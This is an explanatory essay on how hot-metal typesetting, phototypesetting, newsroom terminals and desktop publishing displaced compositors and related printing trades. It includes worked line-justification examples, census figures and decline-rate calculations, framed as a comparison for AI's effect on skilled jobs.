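# How computerised typesetting displaced the printing trades, how fast it happened, and what that implies for AI

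## What did compositors do, and how was their trade organised before computers?

Compositors, or typesetters, turned written copy into type and arranged the type into pages for printing. Until the 1880s they did this by hand, one metal letter at a time. For most of the following century they worked in hot metal, using a keyboard machine called the Linotype to cast fresh type from molten alloy, usually a line at a time. Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, phototypesetting, newsroom computers, desktop publishing and digital prepress removed most of their work. Because compositors were literate, well paid and strongly unionised, and worked with text, their decline is a tempting comparison for what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to skilled jobs today. How good the comparison is depends on what the job involved and how quickly it disappeared.

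### From typescript to printed page

*Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (Kjaer, 1929), a survey for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes in detail how a hot-metal newspaper plant worked. A reporter's typescript went first to the copy cutter, who divided it into sections, or "takes", so that several compositors could set one story at the same time. Each operator clipped a take to a Linotype machine and began to type. The keyboard had about 90 keys, and each keystroke released a small brass mould of one letter, which dropped into place beside the last. Near the end of the line, the operator judged whether another word would fit, or where to divide it, and then worked a lever. The machine widened the spaces to fill the column, forced molten metal against the row of moulds and delivered a slug, a solid bar with the whole line of type along one edge. The operator typed the next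 line while the machine returned the moulds to their channels.

The slugs went to a bench where a compositor or helper inked them and took a proof. A proofreader, often an ageing former compositor, checked the proof while an assistant read the original aloud. Corrections were laborious because nobody could alter a slug. The operator had to recast the line to add a comma, and might have to recast every line to the end of the paragraph to add several words. Meanwhile, hand compositors set headlines and large advertisements. Make-up men then fitted everything into a page-sized metal frame and locked it tight.

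Photoengravers prepared any photographs for printing. They photographed the picture, printed the negative onto sensitised metal and etched away the background with acid, so that the image stood up like type. Stereotypers pressed papier-mâché onto the finished page to make a mould, then cast curved metal plates from it to fit the cylinders of a rotary press. A big daily ran many presses at once and needed a plate of each page for each press. The newspaper that Kjaer followed most closely cast about 57 plates for every four pages in 1926, and the first plate reached the pressroom four minutes after the page left the composing room. Pressmen mounted the plates, adjusted the ink and paper, and ran the presses. The used type went back into the melting pot.

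Each of these trades had its own apprenticeship and its own union. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953), a careers guide, gives figures for the whole American printing industry, newspapers and otherwise:

| Trade | Part of the job | Apprenticeship | US workers around 1950 | US union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand compositor | Headlines, advertisements, page makeup | 6 years | 100,000 or more | International Typographical Union |
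| Linotype operator | Body text and its corrections | 6 years, the last six months on the machine | More than 60,000 | International Typographical Union |
| Photoengraver | Picture plates | 6 years | 11,000 to 12,000 | International Photo-Engravers' Union |
| Stereotyper (counted with electrotypers, who made finer plates for books and magazines) | Moulds and press plates | 5 or 6 years | About 10,000 | International Stereotypers' and Electrotypers' Union |
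| Pressman | Preparing and running the presses | Usually 5 years on newspapers | About 40,000 | International Printing Pressmen's and Assistants' Union |

Compositors outnumbered the other trades in the table by more than two to one. Typing on the Linotype was only a minority of the composing room's work. In Kjaer's plant in 1926, four pages took 145 hours of composing-room labour, of which Linotype operators accounted for 44 and hand compositors for 29. The other half went on proofreading, makeup, machine maintenance, labouring and supervision. A device that only sped up typing would have left most of the room's workers still needed.

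### Why the work was hard to replace

Compositors needed to know spelling, punctuation and grammar well enough to catch a writer's mistakes before setting them, and enough arithmetic to calculate how type would fill a page. They also had to work fast. Printers measured output in ems, an em being a square as wide as the type is high. New York's union agreement of 1926 defined a competent operator as one who set at least 4,500 corrected ems of small type an hour, or roughly three lines of a newspaper column a minute.

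This skill gave compositors bargaining power largely because newspapers had deadlines. A daily paper loses much of its value if it comes out late, and Kjaer found that the larger publishers would accept higher labour costs to get news on sale minutes sooner. They wanted the most compositors at work in the last hours before the presses started, when a dispute or a shortage of workers would do the most damage.

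The six-year apprenticeship is poor evidence that the trade was hard to learn, because the unions had their own reasons for wanting it long. Better evidence comes from how employers who owed the unions nothing responded when the Linotype arrived.

### The chapel and the closed shop

In Britain the basic unit of the trade was the chapel, the union branch inside a single printing firm. Cannon, who started a seven-year apprenticeship in 1942 and later became a sociologist, describes it in *The Compositor in London*. The chapel settled quarrels between members as well as disputes with the employer, and it pressed members to conform in both their drinking and their politics. Compositors also had pension schemes, convalescent homes, initiation ceremonies and a private vocabulary. Cannon calls this an occupational community. For doctoral research finished in 1961, Cannon interviewed a hundred compositors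 and found that they lived more like the middle class than other skilled workers did, but held more radical views.

Many workplaces were closed shops, where the employer hired only union members. One retired London compositor, commenting on Cannon's essay, remembered having to collect a green card from the union before starting any new job. In the United States, Congress outlawed the formal closed shop in 1947, but the unions kept some control over who entered the trade. Apprenticeship was almost the only way to qualify as a journeyman (a fully trained worker) in a union shop, and union contracts fixed how many apprentices an employer could take for each journeyman. This control kept wages up and kept people out. Cannon attributes the near absence of women from the London trade to the men's hostility, and another commenter recalled a mass meeting in about 1953 that the union's general secretary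 opened with the words "Lady and gentlemen".

The International Typographical Union (ITU), which dates from 1852, organised compositors, Linotype operators and many proofreaders in the United States and Canada. Its local branches bargained with employers, but from the late 1880s the national body increasingly set the rules on machines and apprentices.

The National Graphical Association (NGA) was the British counterpart, formed in 1964 when the London compositors' society merged with the union that covered most of the rest of the country. It later absorbed smaller craft societies, including the stereotypers'.

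Printers had strong control over who entered the trade and whether work met its deadline, so they could win terms that baffled outsiders. For example, American employers paid them for setting advertisements that had arrived ready to print, and London employers paid for workers who were not there.

### The first mechanisation

Inventors had been trying to mechanise typesetting since 1822, and Kjaer counts more than 100 machines before 1885. Several could easily outpace a hand compositor, but they were hard to run profitably because of the work around the typing, above all distribution, the sorting of every used letter back into its compartment. According to *Why Linotype Succeeded*, the early machines were profitable only where youths or women did the sorting cheaply. The London Society of Compositors would not tolerate that, so London printers rarely used the machines, but a number of provincial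 papers, which faced weaker unions, did.

Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* began using in July 1886, avoided this problem. Printers melted its slugs down for reuse, so there was nothing to sort and one person could run the machine. By 1896, according to Kjaer's sources, five newspapers that still set type by hand needed an average of 350 hours to set four pages, while five that used machines needed 57, about a sixth of the time.

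The gain for the composing room as a whole was smaller and slower. Four pages took 385 hours by hand in 1896, counting everybody in the room. One representative plant took 204 hours in 1916 and 145 in 1926. Output per hour was therefore about 2.7 times as high in 1926 as in 1896, or 2.4 times using Kjaer's 1926 average of 163 hours for several plants.

In a 1904 study, reprinted in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (Barnett, 1926), the economist George Barnett estimated that Linotypes in the United States and Canada were doing the work of 36,000 hand compositors. About 7,500 of the machines were running at the start of 1904, and each could do the work of four hand compositors. His estimate also allowed for extra shifts and a shorter working day. The number of jobs lost was well below 36,000, because the machines needed operators (union returns show about 10,600) and publishers would never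 have ordered much of that type at the old prices.

Some printers still lost their jobs, and the losses came early. Fifteen New York offices that had installed 293 Linotypes by 1895 cut their printers from 1,512 to 968, or 36 per cent. Linotype shipments were then climbing to a peak in the middle of a business depression, so displaced printers struggled to find other work. Those who suffered most were older compositors who had spent their lives setting plain text and could not become fast enough on a keyboard. Some moved to small towns that did not yet have the machine, and others left printing.

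Employment began to recover after about 1897. Barnett reports a general opinion among printers and publishers that by 1900 the newspapers that had bought Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers as before. Census figures also show a rise, from 85,975 wage earners in 1889 to 120,381 in 1919, before slipping to 117,001 in 1925, although they combine newspapers with periodicals and compositors with all other production workers.

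Cheaper composition brought in more work in several ways. Publishers stopped buying ready-made columns of syndicated type, which they had used only because setting type by hand was expensive. Editors became more willing to throw away type that had already been set. Competing newspapers spent their savings on extra pages, while competing book and commercial printers used theirs to cut prices. The typical newspaper that Kjaer cites grew from 12 pages a day in 1896 to 24 in 1916 and 36 in 1926.

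Compositors avoided job losses more narrowly than one would guess from the employment totals. The number of American dailies rose by about 31 per cent between 1889 and 1925, and if issues everywhere tripled in size, the daily press had roughly four times as many pages to set. Each page needed about 40 per cent as much labour as before, so the total work would have grown by roughly half. If the average issue had only doubled in size, the same rough estimate gives little or no growth. An enormous rise in demand saved the compositors, at a time when the country's population was growing fast and businesses had few other places to advertise.

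Demand created jobs on the Linotype, but publishers could have hired typists to fill them. The ITU's policy helps explain why compositors got them instead. In 1888, with fewer than 100 machines in use, the union's convention advised locals to recognise the Linotype and seek to have union members run it. The next year it made a binding rule that only "practical printers" could do so. Locals negotiated lower "learners' scales" so that employers could afford to retrain their own staff, and some bought or rented machines for members to practise on. The union barred apprentices from the machines, with small exceptions, to save the jobs for displaced men. It discouraged strikes against the machine and asked for an eight-hour day in place of ten, which most operators soon had. In ten large cities, operators' hourly pay in 1904 was about 20 per cent above what hand compositors had earned in 1891.

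Union leaders credited the union's strength for printers keeping the machine work. An organiser for the American Federation of Labor told a federal commission that typists would be running the machines if the union had not taken possession of them. Barnett doubted this, and the evidence supports him. Employers in several cities tried unskilled operators and gave them up. Non-union offices could hire anyone, yet they hired printers, as did offices in other countries, because the machine's output depended on the operator's skill. The only knowledge a hand compositor no longer needed at the keyboard was where each letter lay in the case. He still used the rest of his craft, and had to use it faster. But the union's policy did give its members the chance to prove this before employers had settled on other workers. By 1904 more than 92 per cent of the machine workers in the ITU's returns belonged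 to the union, a larger share than in any other branch of the trade, though the returns probably missed more non-members than members.

Printers therefore had an encouraging precedent when the next wave of machines arrived, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics drew on it in its forecasts. In the early 1950s the Bureau knew of typewriters that could produce even columns ready for the camera, and of the Fotosetter, which set type on film. It thought such devices would spread gradually and might even lead to more printing by making it cheaper, as the Linotype had. It warned that hand compositors faced a slow decline, but it expected employment of Linotype operators to keep rising for some time, though it might eventually fall.

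## Which parts of the work did each new technology take over?

The Linotype sped up typesetting but left it in printers' hands. Of the technologies that followed, perforated tape, computerised line-breaking and phototypesetting took over some of the tasks in the composing room. Compositors still did the rest, and those willing to learn the new machines could hope to run them. Direct input and desktop publishing moved typesetting out of the printing trade. Reporters, advertising clerks and designers now produced type as part of their existing jobs, so compositors could no longer keep the work by learning a new machine.

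The dates below are rough, because large and small printers often bought the same equipment ten years apart.

| Technology | When it spread | Task it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perforated tape | 1930s, faster after 1951 | Typing at the Linotype itself |
| Computer hyphenation and justification | From about 1963 | Deciding where each line ends |
| Phototypesetting | 1960s and 1970s | Casting type, building pages in metal, moulding press plates |
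| Optical character readers and video terminals | 1970s | Retyping the writer's copy |
| Desktop publishing | From 1985 | Setting type for customers who could now set their own |
| Imagesetters, scanners and page software | Late 1980s and 1990s | Pasting up pages, separating colours, assembling film |
| Computer-to-plate | From the mid-1990s | Making film and exposing plates from it |

### Typing away from the Linotype

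A hand-operated Linotype could go no faster than the person at its keyboard, and New York's union agreement of 1926 set the expected rate at only about three lines a minute. The Teletypesetter, which American newspapers began to use in the 1930s, separated the typing from the casting. An operator used a keyboard much like a typewriter's to punch each letter into a paper tape as a pattern of holes. A tape reader attached to the Linotype sensed the holes and released the letter moulds in the same order. The Linotype no longer had to pause while its operator deciphered a reporter's copy, and one person could look after several machines. By 1966 the fastest linecasting machines produced 15 newspaper lines a minute, according to the National Academies' *Computerized Publishing*, an appendix to a report on machine translation.

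From 1951 the American news agencies sent out stories as signals that punched tape in each subscriber's office, so newspapers in many towns could set the same story from one operator's typing.

The tape operator no longer worked beside a pot of molten metal, but still had to judge where to end every line, using a scale on the keyboard that showed how much of the column was left. A fast office typist could not do this without training.

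### Ending a line by arithmetic

Justification means spacing out a line so that it exactly fills the column, which gives printed text its straight right-hand edge. The Linotype had always done this spacing automatically, but its operator chose where each line ended. That choice was the first part of a compositor's judgement that programmers put into software. The typist now punched a tape with no line endings. A computer read the tape, added up the widths of the letters and spaces, compared the total with the column width, and punched a second tape with the line endings in place.

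Suppose a story begins "The council approved the new transportation budget" and the column is 170 units wide. In a simplified typeface, the hyphen and the letters f, i, j, l, r and t are 3 units wide, m and w are 8, capitals are 7 and all other letters are 5. A space between words can be 4 to 8 units wide.

The program adds words until the line overflows. The first five words take up 117 units of a 170-unit line. "Transportation" needs another 58, which makes 175 before any spaces, so the whole word cannot fit. If the line ends at "new", the remaining 53 units are spread across four gaps, which will look too wide. The program therefore has to divide the word. It looks up or works out the permitted breaks, trans-por-ta-tion, and tests them from the right.

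| Line ends with | Letters and hyphen | Units left for spaces | Gaps | Units per gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transportation | 175 | None | 5 | None | Too long |
| new | 117 | 53 | 4 | 13.3 | Too loose |
| transporta- | 162 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | Too tight |
| transpor- | 154 | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | Too tight |
| trans- | 141 | 29 | 5 | 5.8 | Fits |

The program ends the line at "trans-", makes four gaps 6 units wide and one gap 5, and starts the next line with "portation".

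Even a computer of 1963 could do the arithmetic easily, but finding where words could be divided was harder. Programmers had two main methods. They could write rules, but English word division is too irregular for rules to be right every time. "Divide after the prefix trans-" works for "transportation" but produces "trans-ient" where a dictionary has "tran-sient". Or they could store a dictionary, which took far more memory. Even then, a dictionary alone cannot determine where to divide "record", which is "rec-ord" as a noun and "re-cord" as a verb.

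According to the National Academies, some photographic typesetting machines could make letters slightly wider or narrower, so a program could fill a line by adjusting the type instead of hyphenating a word. A sample passage had 15 hyphens in the US Government Printing Office's standard format and none when reset this way.

The first newspaper to try computerised typesetting, in the early 1960s, failed. Three years later, printers around the world had about 200 computers in use or on order. Users reported that typists produced more once they could ignore spacing and hyphens, and that new operators took less time to train. The shorter training was the greater threat to compositors. The need for a printer's knowledge had kept unskilled operators off the Linotype, but a good typist needed much less of that knowledge once software decided where lines ended.

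Other parts of the craft took longer to automate. In 1967 the National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Typographic-Quality Typesetting Techniques* reviewed all the methods then on sale or in development. They ranged from those in which a skilled keyboard operator still made all the compositor's decisions to those in which the input was plain text and the equipment did nearly everything else, with others at every point in between.

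### Film, paper and paste

Phototypesetting machines exposed letters onto film or photographic paper instead of casting them in metal. One early machine, the Photon, set its first complete book in 1953 and its first newspaper work in 1954. The Vineyard Gazette, a small Massachusetts newspaper, described how a later model worked. A strip of film carrying the alphabet ran round a drum that spun at more than 1,800 revolutions a minute. As the required letter came past, a lamp inside the drum flashed for a few microseconds. The light passed through the letter, then through a lens that set its size, and struck a moving sheet of photographic paper. Punched tape specified which letters to expose.

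Faster models replaced the spinning film with a cathode ray tube. A 1983 New Zealand newspaper article in the archive Papers Past describes a machine that built up each letter from tiny lines on the tube, much as a television builds a picture, while photographic paper moved across it at high speed. The letters existed only as computer code until the tube drew them.

These machines varied enormously in speed. By 1966 the newest and most expensive models could set between 1,000 and 2,000 lines a minute, but a phototypesetter that Salt Lake City's newspapers installed in 1968 set only 18, hardly more than the best tape-driven Linotypes. By the mid-1970s newspapers could generally set several hundred lines a minute, and manufacturers such as Compugraphic were also selling slower machines cheap enough for small weeklies.

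Some printers disliked the results. The Alexander Lawson Archive's *New Technology And Typesetting*, a trade column from January 1969, complains that engineers judged a letter by how quickly a machine could draw it. Finely drawn letters took up more computer storage, which was expensive. The complaint was more about the new high-speed tubes than about photographic typesetting in general, since good photographic type could match or surpass metal.

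The change from metal to paper mattered as much to the composing room as the speed. Workers developed the long strip of text from the phototypesetter, trimmed it, waxed the back and stuck it to a page-sized board, alongside the headlines, advertisements and spaces for pictures. They corrected mistakes by cutting out the line with a blade and sticking a new one over the gap. A camera operator then photographed the board, and a platemaker used the negative to expose a light-sensitive printing plate.

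Paste-up replaced page makeup in metal and needed less of the old skill. In metal, every piece of type and spacing was a rectangular block that had to lock tight inside a frame. The *Los Angeles Times* had already dismantled its metal composing room when the journalist John Fleischman visited in the late 1970s. He learned that an advertisement with its type at an angle had once taken half an hour to build, while a paste-up worker could just stick the paper down crooked.

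The stereotypers lost more work than the compositors at this stage. Without a metal page, they had nothing to press a mould from and no reason to cast heavy plates. The compositors' work changed, but someone still had to retype the reporter's copy, proofread it, and assemble the page by hand.

### Why the early systems saved so little

Typing had become the bottleneck, and the new typesetting machines did little to reduce it. A machine that set 1,000 lines a minute had little effect on a newspaper's wage bill while people typed at the old pace. If each typist produced three lines a minute, one machine could handle the output of more than 300 typists. Even if computerised line endings had doubled the typists' speed, it could have handled the output of more than 160.

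In the routine the National Academies describe, a reporter typed a story and an editor marked changes on the paper. In some offices the reporter's typewriter also punched a tape, so an operator had to punch only the corrections. In others, an operator retyped the whole story. The computer then worked out the line endings, and the tape drove a typesetting machine. The rest of production went on almost exactly as it had before computers.

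If software had let the Linotype operators at Kjaer's newspaper plant of 1926 type a third faster, the plant would have saved 11 of their 44 hours on every four pages, or less than 8 per cent of the composing room's total hours. The plant would have had to pay for the computer out of that saving. The proportions had no doubt shifted by the 1960s, but the saving would still have been small unless the operators' share had become far larger.

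Book publishers had the same experience. In 1969 Daniel Melcher, chairman of the publishing company R.R. Bowker, wrote that most large publishers had computers but very few reported net savings from any use of them, and most had gone through "agonies" in converting (quoted in Improbable Research's *Computer Usefulness, 1969 and Now*). He reported that typesetting costs had fallen only modestly. Companies with sales of $5 million expected to save money when they reached $10 million, and those at $10 million expected to save at $20 million.

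Melcher also mentions some systems analysts who promised to cut the cost of typesetting by 80 per cent. According to their small print, the author would have to do the compositor's work and stop making corrections on the proofs. Melcher joked that any publisher who could arrange this would save a fortune with or without a computer. Within ten years newspapers had arranged most of it, because their authors were employees who already typed for a living.

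Phototypesetting did not guarantee savings either. When the weekly *Yellow Springs News* in Ohio changed from metal type to paste-up and offset printing, its publisher, Ken Champney, told Fleischman he expected to spend as much as before. Making up pages and advertisements would be cheaper, but the paper now had to pay a plant 30 miles away to do the printing.

### Direct input

With direct input, the typesetting system used the keystrokes of the writer or advertising clerk, so compositors no longer had to retype the text.

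Optical character readers, which turned typed pages into computer code, were a halfway stage. Reporters used electric typewriters with a typeface that the scanner could recognise. In 1967 the National Bureau of Standards still listed automatic character recognition as a possibility. Newspapers adopted it in the early 1970s because it let reporters keep their typewriters and cost less than giving everybody a terminal. But if an editor crossed out a paragraph or scribbled in the margin, the scanner could not read the page, so somebody had to enter the changes in a form it could handle.

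A video terminal joined a keyboard to a screen and connected both to a central computer, so a reporter could write a story, and an editor could cut or rewrite it, before anyone set any type. TIME's *News by Computer* reported in the early 1970s that the two big American news agencies, the Associated Press and United Press International, were among the first to install them. Newspapers followed quickly, and by July 1978 American newspaper offices had more than 10,000 terminals. The *Los Angeles Times* called its version the News Editing System, and its editorial network eventually grew to more than 1,200 terminals, according to the National Academies' *Telecommunication in the News Industry*.

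The trade called such an arrangement a "front end system". Fleischman explains that terminals replaced the reporter's typewriter and the editor's pencil, while computer-driven machines at the other end replaced the Linotype. He found nearly 12,000 people inspecting this kind of equipment at a newspaper industry convention in Anaheim, California. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The L.A. Times Part One*, written before New York's conversion, reports that hot metal survived only at rural weeklies and a few big-city dailies.

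Direct input changed the economics because it removed a whole stage, the retyping of copy by Linotype operators. On Kjaer's proportions, a newspaper that no longer needed these operators would have saved all 44 of their hours, four times what it gained by making them a third faster. It would also have saved much of the proofreading, because retyping no longer introduced new mistakes. A clerk who took a classified advertisement over the telephone also typed it only once, and that entry could produce both the type and the bill.

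Publishers gained time too. TIME reported that one large American daily with a computerised newsroom could add late news 15 minutes before the presses started, instead of an hour before. A former employee of the *Milwaukee Journal*, commenting on an Open Culture article about the end of hot metal, recalled that the *Journal*'s conversion in 1976 cut the time needed to make a story ready for the press from 42 minutes to about eight. This is one person's memory from decades later, but the gain is similar in size to the one TIME reported.

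Fast phototypesetters had existed since the mid-1960s, so none of this required a great advance in typesetting machines. But newspapers had lacked enough screens and computer storage in the newsroom and, in unionised cities, the right to use them. TIME called resistance by craft unions the biggest obstacle to automation and gave *The New York Times* as an example.

### *The New York Times* leaves hot metal

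The last hot-metal edition of the *Times* was dated Sunday 2 July 1978. Compositors set it on the evening of Saturday 1 July, according to *Times* reporter David W. Dunlap. The next night, the staff produced the first edition without Linotypes, dated 3 July. The company had the right to make this change under an eleven-year contract, which New York's compositors had approved in 1974 by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*.

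| Step | Last hot-metal edition | Edition of 3 July |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the text | Linotype operator retypes the reporter's copy | Reporter types the story at a terminal |
| Editing | Pencil on paper | On the screen |
| Ending lines | Operator's judgement | Computer |
| Making type | Up to 14 lines a minute on each Linotype | About 1,000 lines a minute |
| Correcting type | Recast the line in metal | Change the stored text and reset it, or paste in a new line |
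| Building the page | Lock metal into a frame | Trim, wax and paste paper onto a board |
| Making the plate | Mould the page and cast a 40-pound lead plate | Photograph the page and expose a plate |
| Equipment | 60 or 61 Linotypes, down from 160 | About 250 newsroom terminals, computers and phototypesetters |

The speeds come from The Loop (2016), a blog quoting the design website Colossal. They are plausible, because the National Academies' appendix gives almost the same figure for the fastest linecasters. But the ratio of 1,000 to 14 is a poor measure of how much faster the *Times* could produce a newspaper, because it compares the whole new system with a single Linotype running at full efficiency. The last 60 Linotypes could together have cast 840 lines a minute at that rate, or 180 at the union's 1926 standard. The larger change was in labour. Sixty manually operated Linotypes needed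 60 operators, while the phototypesetters used text that reporters and editors had already typed.

The change took more than one night. The *Times* ran 160 Linotypes before the conversion, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. By the last night, 61 remained according to the Library of Congress's *The Linotype* (2022), or 60 according to The Loop. If those figures count the same kind of machine, the *Times* had already removed about 100.

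Many later accounts draw on a documentary about the last hot-metal night by David Loeb Weiss, a *Times* proofreader. The crew filmed at least some of its closing scenes long after the conversion, because ruk.ca's *Farewell etaoin shrdlu* identifies the edition on the paste-up boards as that of 2 March 1980. Metal Type's *Farewell etaoin shrdlu* (2017) infers from these scenes that the new equipment was already producing most of the paper. That may be true, but scenes filmed so late are poor evidence for it.

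The newsroom changed as much as the composing room. Carla Marie Rupp, a former editor of the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*, quotes the paper's own description of its 250 or so terminals, which cost about $9,000 each, or roughly $2.25 million for the terminals alone. When a reporter finished a story, a few keystrokes sent it to the computer's memory, ready for editing and typesetting. But the business section's computers once crashed at deadline, and for 20 minutes the staff could only wait.

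Open Culture's *The End of an Era* (2020) reports that one printer in Weiss's film said 26 years of knowledge were "all locked up in a little box now called a computer". This was true of what he knew about line endings and spacing, but much of what he knew was how to handle metal, which the new process didn't require.

### Desktop publishing

At newspapers, composition moved from the printing trade to the newsroom. Other customers still depended on compositors in the early 1980s, because most could not afford a dedicated typesetting system. A designer preparing a brochure would choose a typeface, mark the size and column width on the typescript, and send it to a typesetting firm. The firm charged for the strips of type it returned, and charged again if the customer wanted changes.

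Four products changed this within about 18 months. Apple's Macintosh, released in January 1984, showed text on screen in close to its printed form. Adobe's PostScript, a page description language from the same year, stored a page as instructions, such as which letter to draw, in which typeface, at what size and where. The printer then turned these instructions into dots. Apple's LaserWriter, announced in January 1985 at just under $7,000, was an office printer that could do this. PageMaker, which the software company Aldus released that July, let users arrange columns, headlines and pictures on the Macintosh's screen.

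PostScript connected the office to the printing trade because its instructions did not depend on any one machine. The LaserWriter printed 300 dots to the inch, which was good enough for a newsletter but visibly rougher than professional type. According to the newspaper publishers' association WAN-IFRA, Linotype began developing laser imagesetters in 1984, which exposed type and pictures together on film at 2,540 dots to the inch. That is about eight times as fine as the LaserWriter in each direction. A designer could check a page on the office printer, then send the same file to a firm with an imagesetter and get back professional type. Linotype also licensed many of its typefaces to computer manufacturers, so customers could use typefaces that had once been a reason to go to a typesetter.

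A layout program on the customer's own computer now handled hyphenation and justification. It also handled page makeup, which the newsroom terminals of the 1970s had mostly left to paste-up workers. The typesetting firm, which had once sold hours of composition, now only ran the file through its imagesetter, and this took an operator minutes. Designers took over much of the work, often without meaning to become typesetters.

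The industry had expected something like this for years, though in a different form. *The New Era in Composition* (1978) predicted that text and artwork would come together on a screen as a finished page, that lasers would make plates directly from the data, and that this would make all existing systems obsolete. The prediction was sound, but making plates this way took nearly 20 years to become ordinary practice, and cheap personal computers running general-purpose software did much of the work.

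### From page file to printing plate

The last group of technologies removed the handwork that phototypesetting had created. Equipment for setting whole pages was on sale by 1982. *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982), a study by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, describes typesetters that displayed columns on a screen for checking and could then produce an entire page, whereas older methods produced only single lines. Once text, headlines and pictures were all in one file, an imagesetter could expose the complete page on film, so nobody had to wax the pieces and paste them together.

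Pictures, especially colour ones, delayed this for some time. A press prints a colour photograph in four inks, usually cyan, magenta, yellow and black, and each ink needs its own plate. To make the plates, a camera operator photographed the original through coloured filters, producing a separate film for each ink. Skilled retouchers adjusted the films by hand. Film assemblers, called strippers, then cut the text and picture films and taped them in position on large sheets, one for each ink. If a piece was slightly out of place, the colours would not line up.

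Electronic scanners took over the camera's part in this during the 1970s, and *Trends in Printing* (1979) lists scanners and electronic page makeup among the industry's new developments. These were costly specialist machines run by printing firms. From the late 1980s, cheaper scanners and programs such as QuarkXPress (1987) and Photoshop (1990) let people lay out pages and correct pictures on the same kind of desktop computer. The software separated the finished page into its four inks, and the imagesetter produced a sheet of film for each, with everything already in position. Film assemblers no longer had to cut and tape the film together, and whoever prepared the file took over much of the retouchers' work.

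Computer-to-plate systems then replaced film. A laser wrote the page straight onto the printing plate, so printers no longer needed an imagesetter and no longer had to develop film or expose plates through it. Commercial systems came into use in the first half of the 1990s and spread quickly after about 1995, though smaller printers kept using film well into the next decade.

This sequence was hard on workers who had adapted to the earlier changes. A compositor who left the Linotype for a paste-up board in 1975 was learning a job that page software would be replacing by 1990. The film trades gained work as metal declined, then lost it. By the end of the 1990s, a prepress department's main task was to receive customers' files, check them for missing typefaces and wrongly prepared colours, and send the corrected pages to the platemaking machine.

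## How fast did employment fall?

The occupation took decades to shrink, even though a single newspaper could stop setting metal type overnight. The number of compositors in the United States barely changed between 1930 and 1960 and fell slowly in the 1960s. In percentage terms, it probably fell fastest after desktop publishing arrived in 1985. This is uncertain because government statisticians kept changing how they classified and counted these workers, so no single series covers the whole period from metal type to the present.

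### The census counts, 1920 to 1970

The longest run of figures comes from the Census Bureau, which counted 140,000 "compositors and typesetters" in 1920, 184,000 in 1930, 181,000 in 1940 and 182,000 in 1950. These are counts of people rather than jobs, and they include those looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates for hand compositors and Linotype operators around 1950 add up to a similar total, which suggests that both agencies were counting the same group. Printing and publishing had about 725,000 jobs in 1949, or roughly four for every compositor, although some compositors worked elsewhere, such as in government printing plants.

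The number of compositors in the United States stayed the same between 1930 and 1960 while the labour force grew by 40 per cent, so their share of it fell from 0.38 to 0.27 per cent. This relative decline began before any newspaper bought a computer.

After 1950 the Census Bureau twice revised its list of occupations. Each time it reclassified the previous census under the new codes, so one decade can be compared with the next. The table has two columns for 1960. The 1950 figures are comparable only with the first, and the 1970 figures only with the second.

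| Thousands of workers | 1950 (1960 codes) | 1960 (1960 codes) | 1960 (1970 codes) | 1970 (1970 codes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositors and typesetters | 179 | 183 | 193 | 163 |
| Electrotypers and stereotypers | 12 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Photoengravers and lithographers | 29 | 25 | 28 | 33 |
| Pressmen and plate printers | 50 | 75 | 85 | 160 |

The number of compositors fell by 16 per cent between 1960 and 1970 when both years are counted on the same codes. Comparing the 183,000 counted in 1960 on the older codes with the 163,000 counted in 1970 on the newer ones gives a fall of 11 per cent. Part of the difference is probably apprentices, because the older codes put printing apprentices on a separate line, with 12,000 of them in 1960, and the newer codes have no such line.

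Employment in the other trades followed the order in which the technologies arrived. The number of stereotypers and electrotypers was falling by 1960. Photoengravers and lithographers, who worked with cameras and film, gained jobs in the 1960s as printers moved away from metal. The number of pressmen nearly doubled in that decade. Some of that increase may be workers who were reclassified, but it is not evidence that Americans were printing less.

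### From a count to a rate

A percentage fall means little without the time it took. If an occupation has N0 workers at the start of a period and N1 workers t years later, the annual rate of decline is

r = 1 − (N1/N0)^(1/t)

Employment of compositors fell by 1.7 per cent a year in the 1960s. N1/N0 for the decade is 163/193, or 0.845, and the tenth root of 0.845 is 0.983, so r is 0.017.

The half-life is the time employment would take to halve if it kept falling at that rate:

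half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)

With r at 1.7 per cent, the half-life is 0.693 divided by 0.0169, or 41 years. Few occupations decline at a constant rate for that long, so a half-life is best read as another way of stating the current rate of decline. A growing occupation has no half-life, so there is none for compositors in the 1950s, when their number rose by about 0.2 per cent a year.

### Why the series breaks after 1970

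The historical census tables stop at 1970, just before newsroom terminals spread. The government's monthly household survey provides annual figures for detailed occupations from 1972. *Occupational winners and losers*, a 1982 article by Leon, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, starts from that year because earlier figures did not use comparable definitions for every occupation. The survey adopted a new classification in 1983, two years before PageMaker was released, which breaks the series in the middle of the most important decade for this question.

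The Bureau also began to estimate employment in each occupation from a survey of employers, starting with figures for 1978. Leon explains that this survey counts jobs, while the household survey counts people. A compositor who worked days at a newspaper and Saturdays at a print shop was therefore counted twice in the employers' survey.

Linking the figures from old editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the Bureau's careers guide, would not solve the problem. Pilot (1999), reviewing the guide's first 50 years, notes that its information changed significantly as statistical data and methods improved.

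The meaning of the job title changed too. The census tables listed compositors as craftsmen, beside electricians and toolmakers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *F736 Typesetters and Compositors* (2001), a definition for its wage survey, classified them as a kind of printing machine operator. Other statistics dropped the title and counted the remaining typesetters as prepress workers, along with the people who prepared film and made plates.

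*Prepress Technicians and Workers*, a chapter of the Handbook, gives 119,000 jobs for this group in 2006. Of these, 71,000 were held by prepress technicians proper and 48,000 by job printers, who prepared the work and also ran the press, usually in small shops. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' table *Fastest declining occupations*, updated in August 2026, lists 24,700 jobs for prepress technicians in 2025 and, separately, 4,600 for desktop publishers.

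The 71,000 is the right figure to compare with 2025, because the occupational title is the same, although its code number has changed. On that basis, employment fell by 5.4 per cent a year, with a half-life of about 12 years. Starting from 119,000 would give a fall of 7.9 per cent a year and a half-life of about eight years, but only because that figure includes job printers and the 2025 figure does not.

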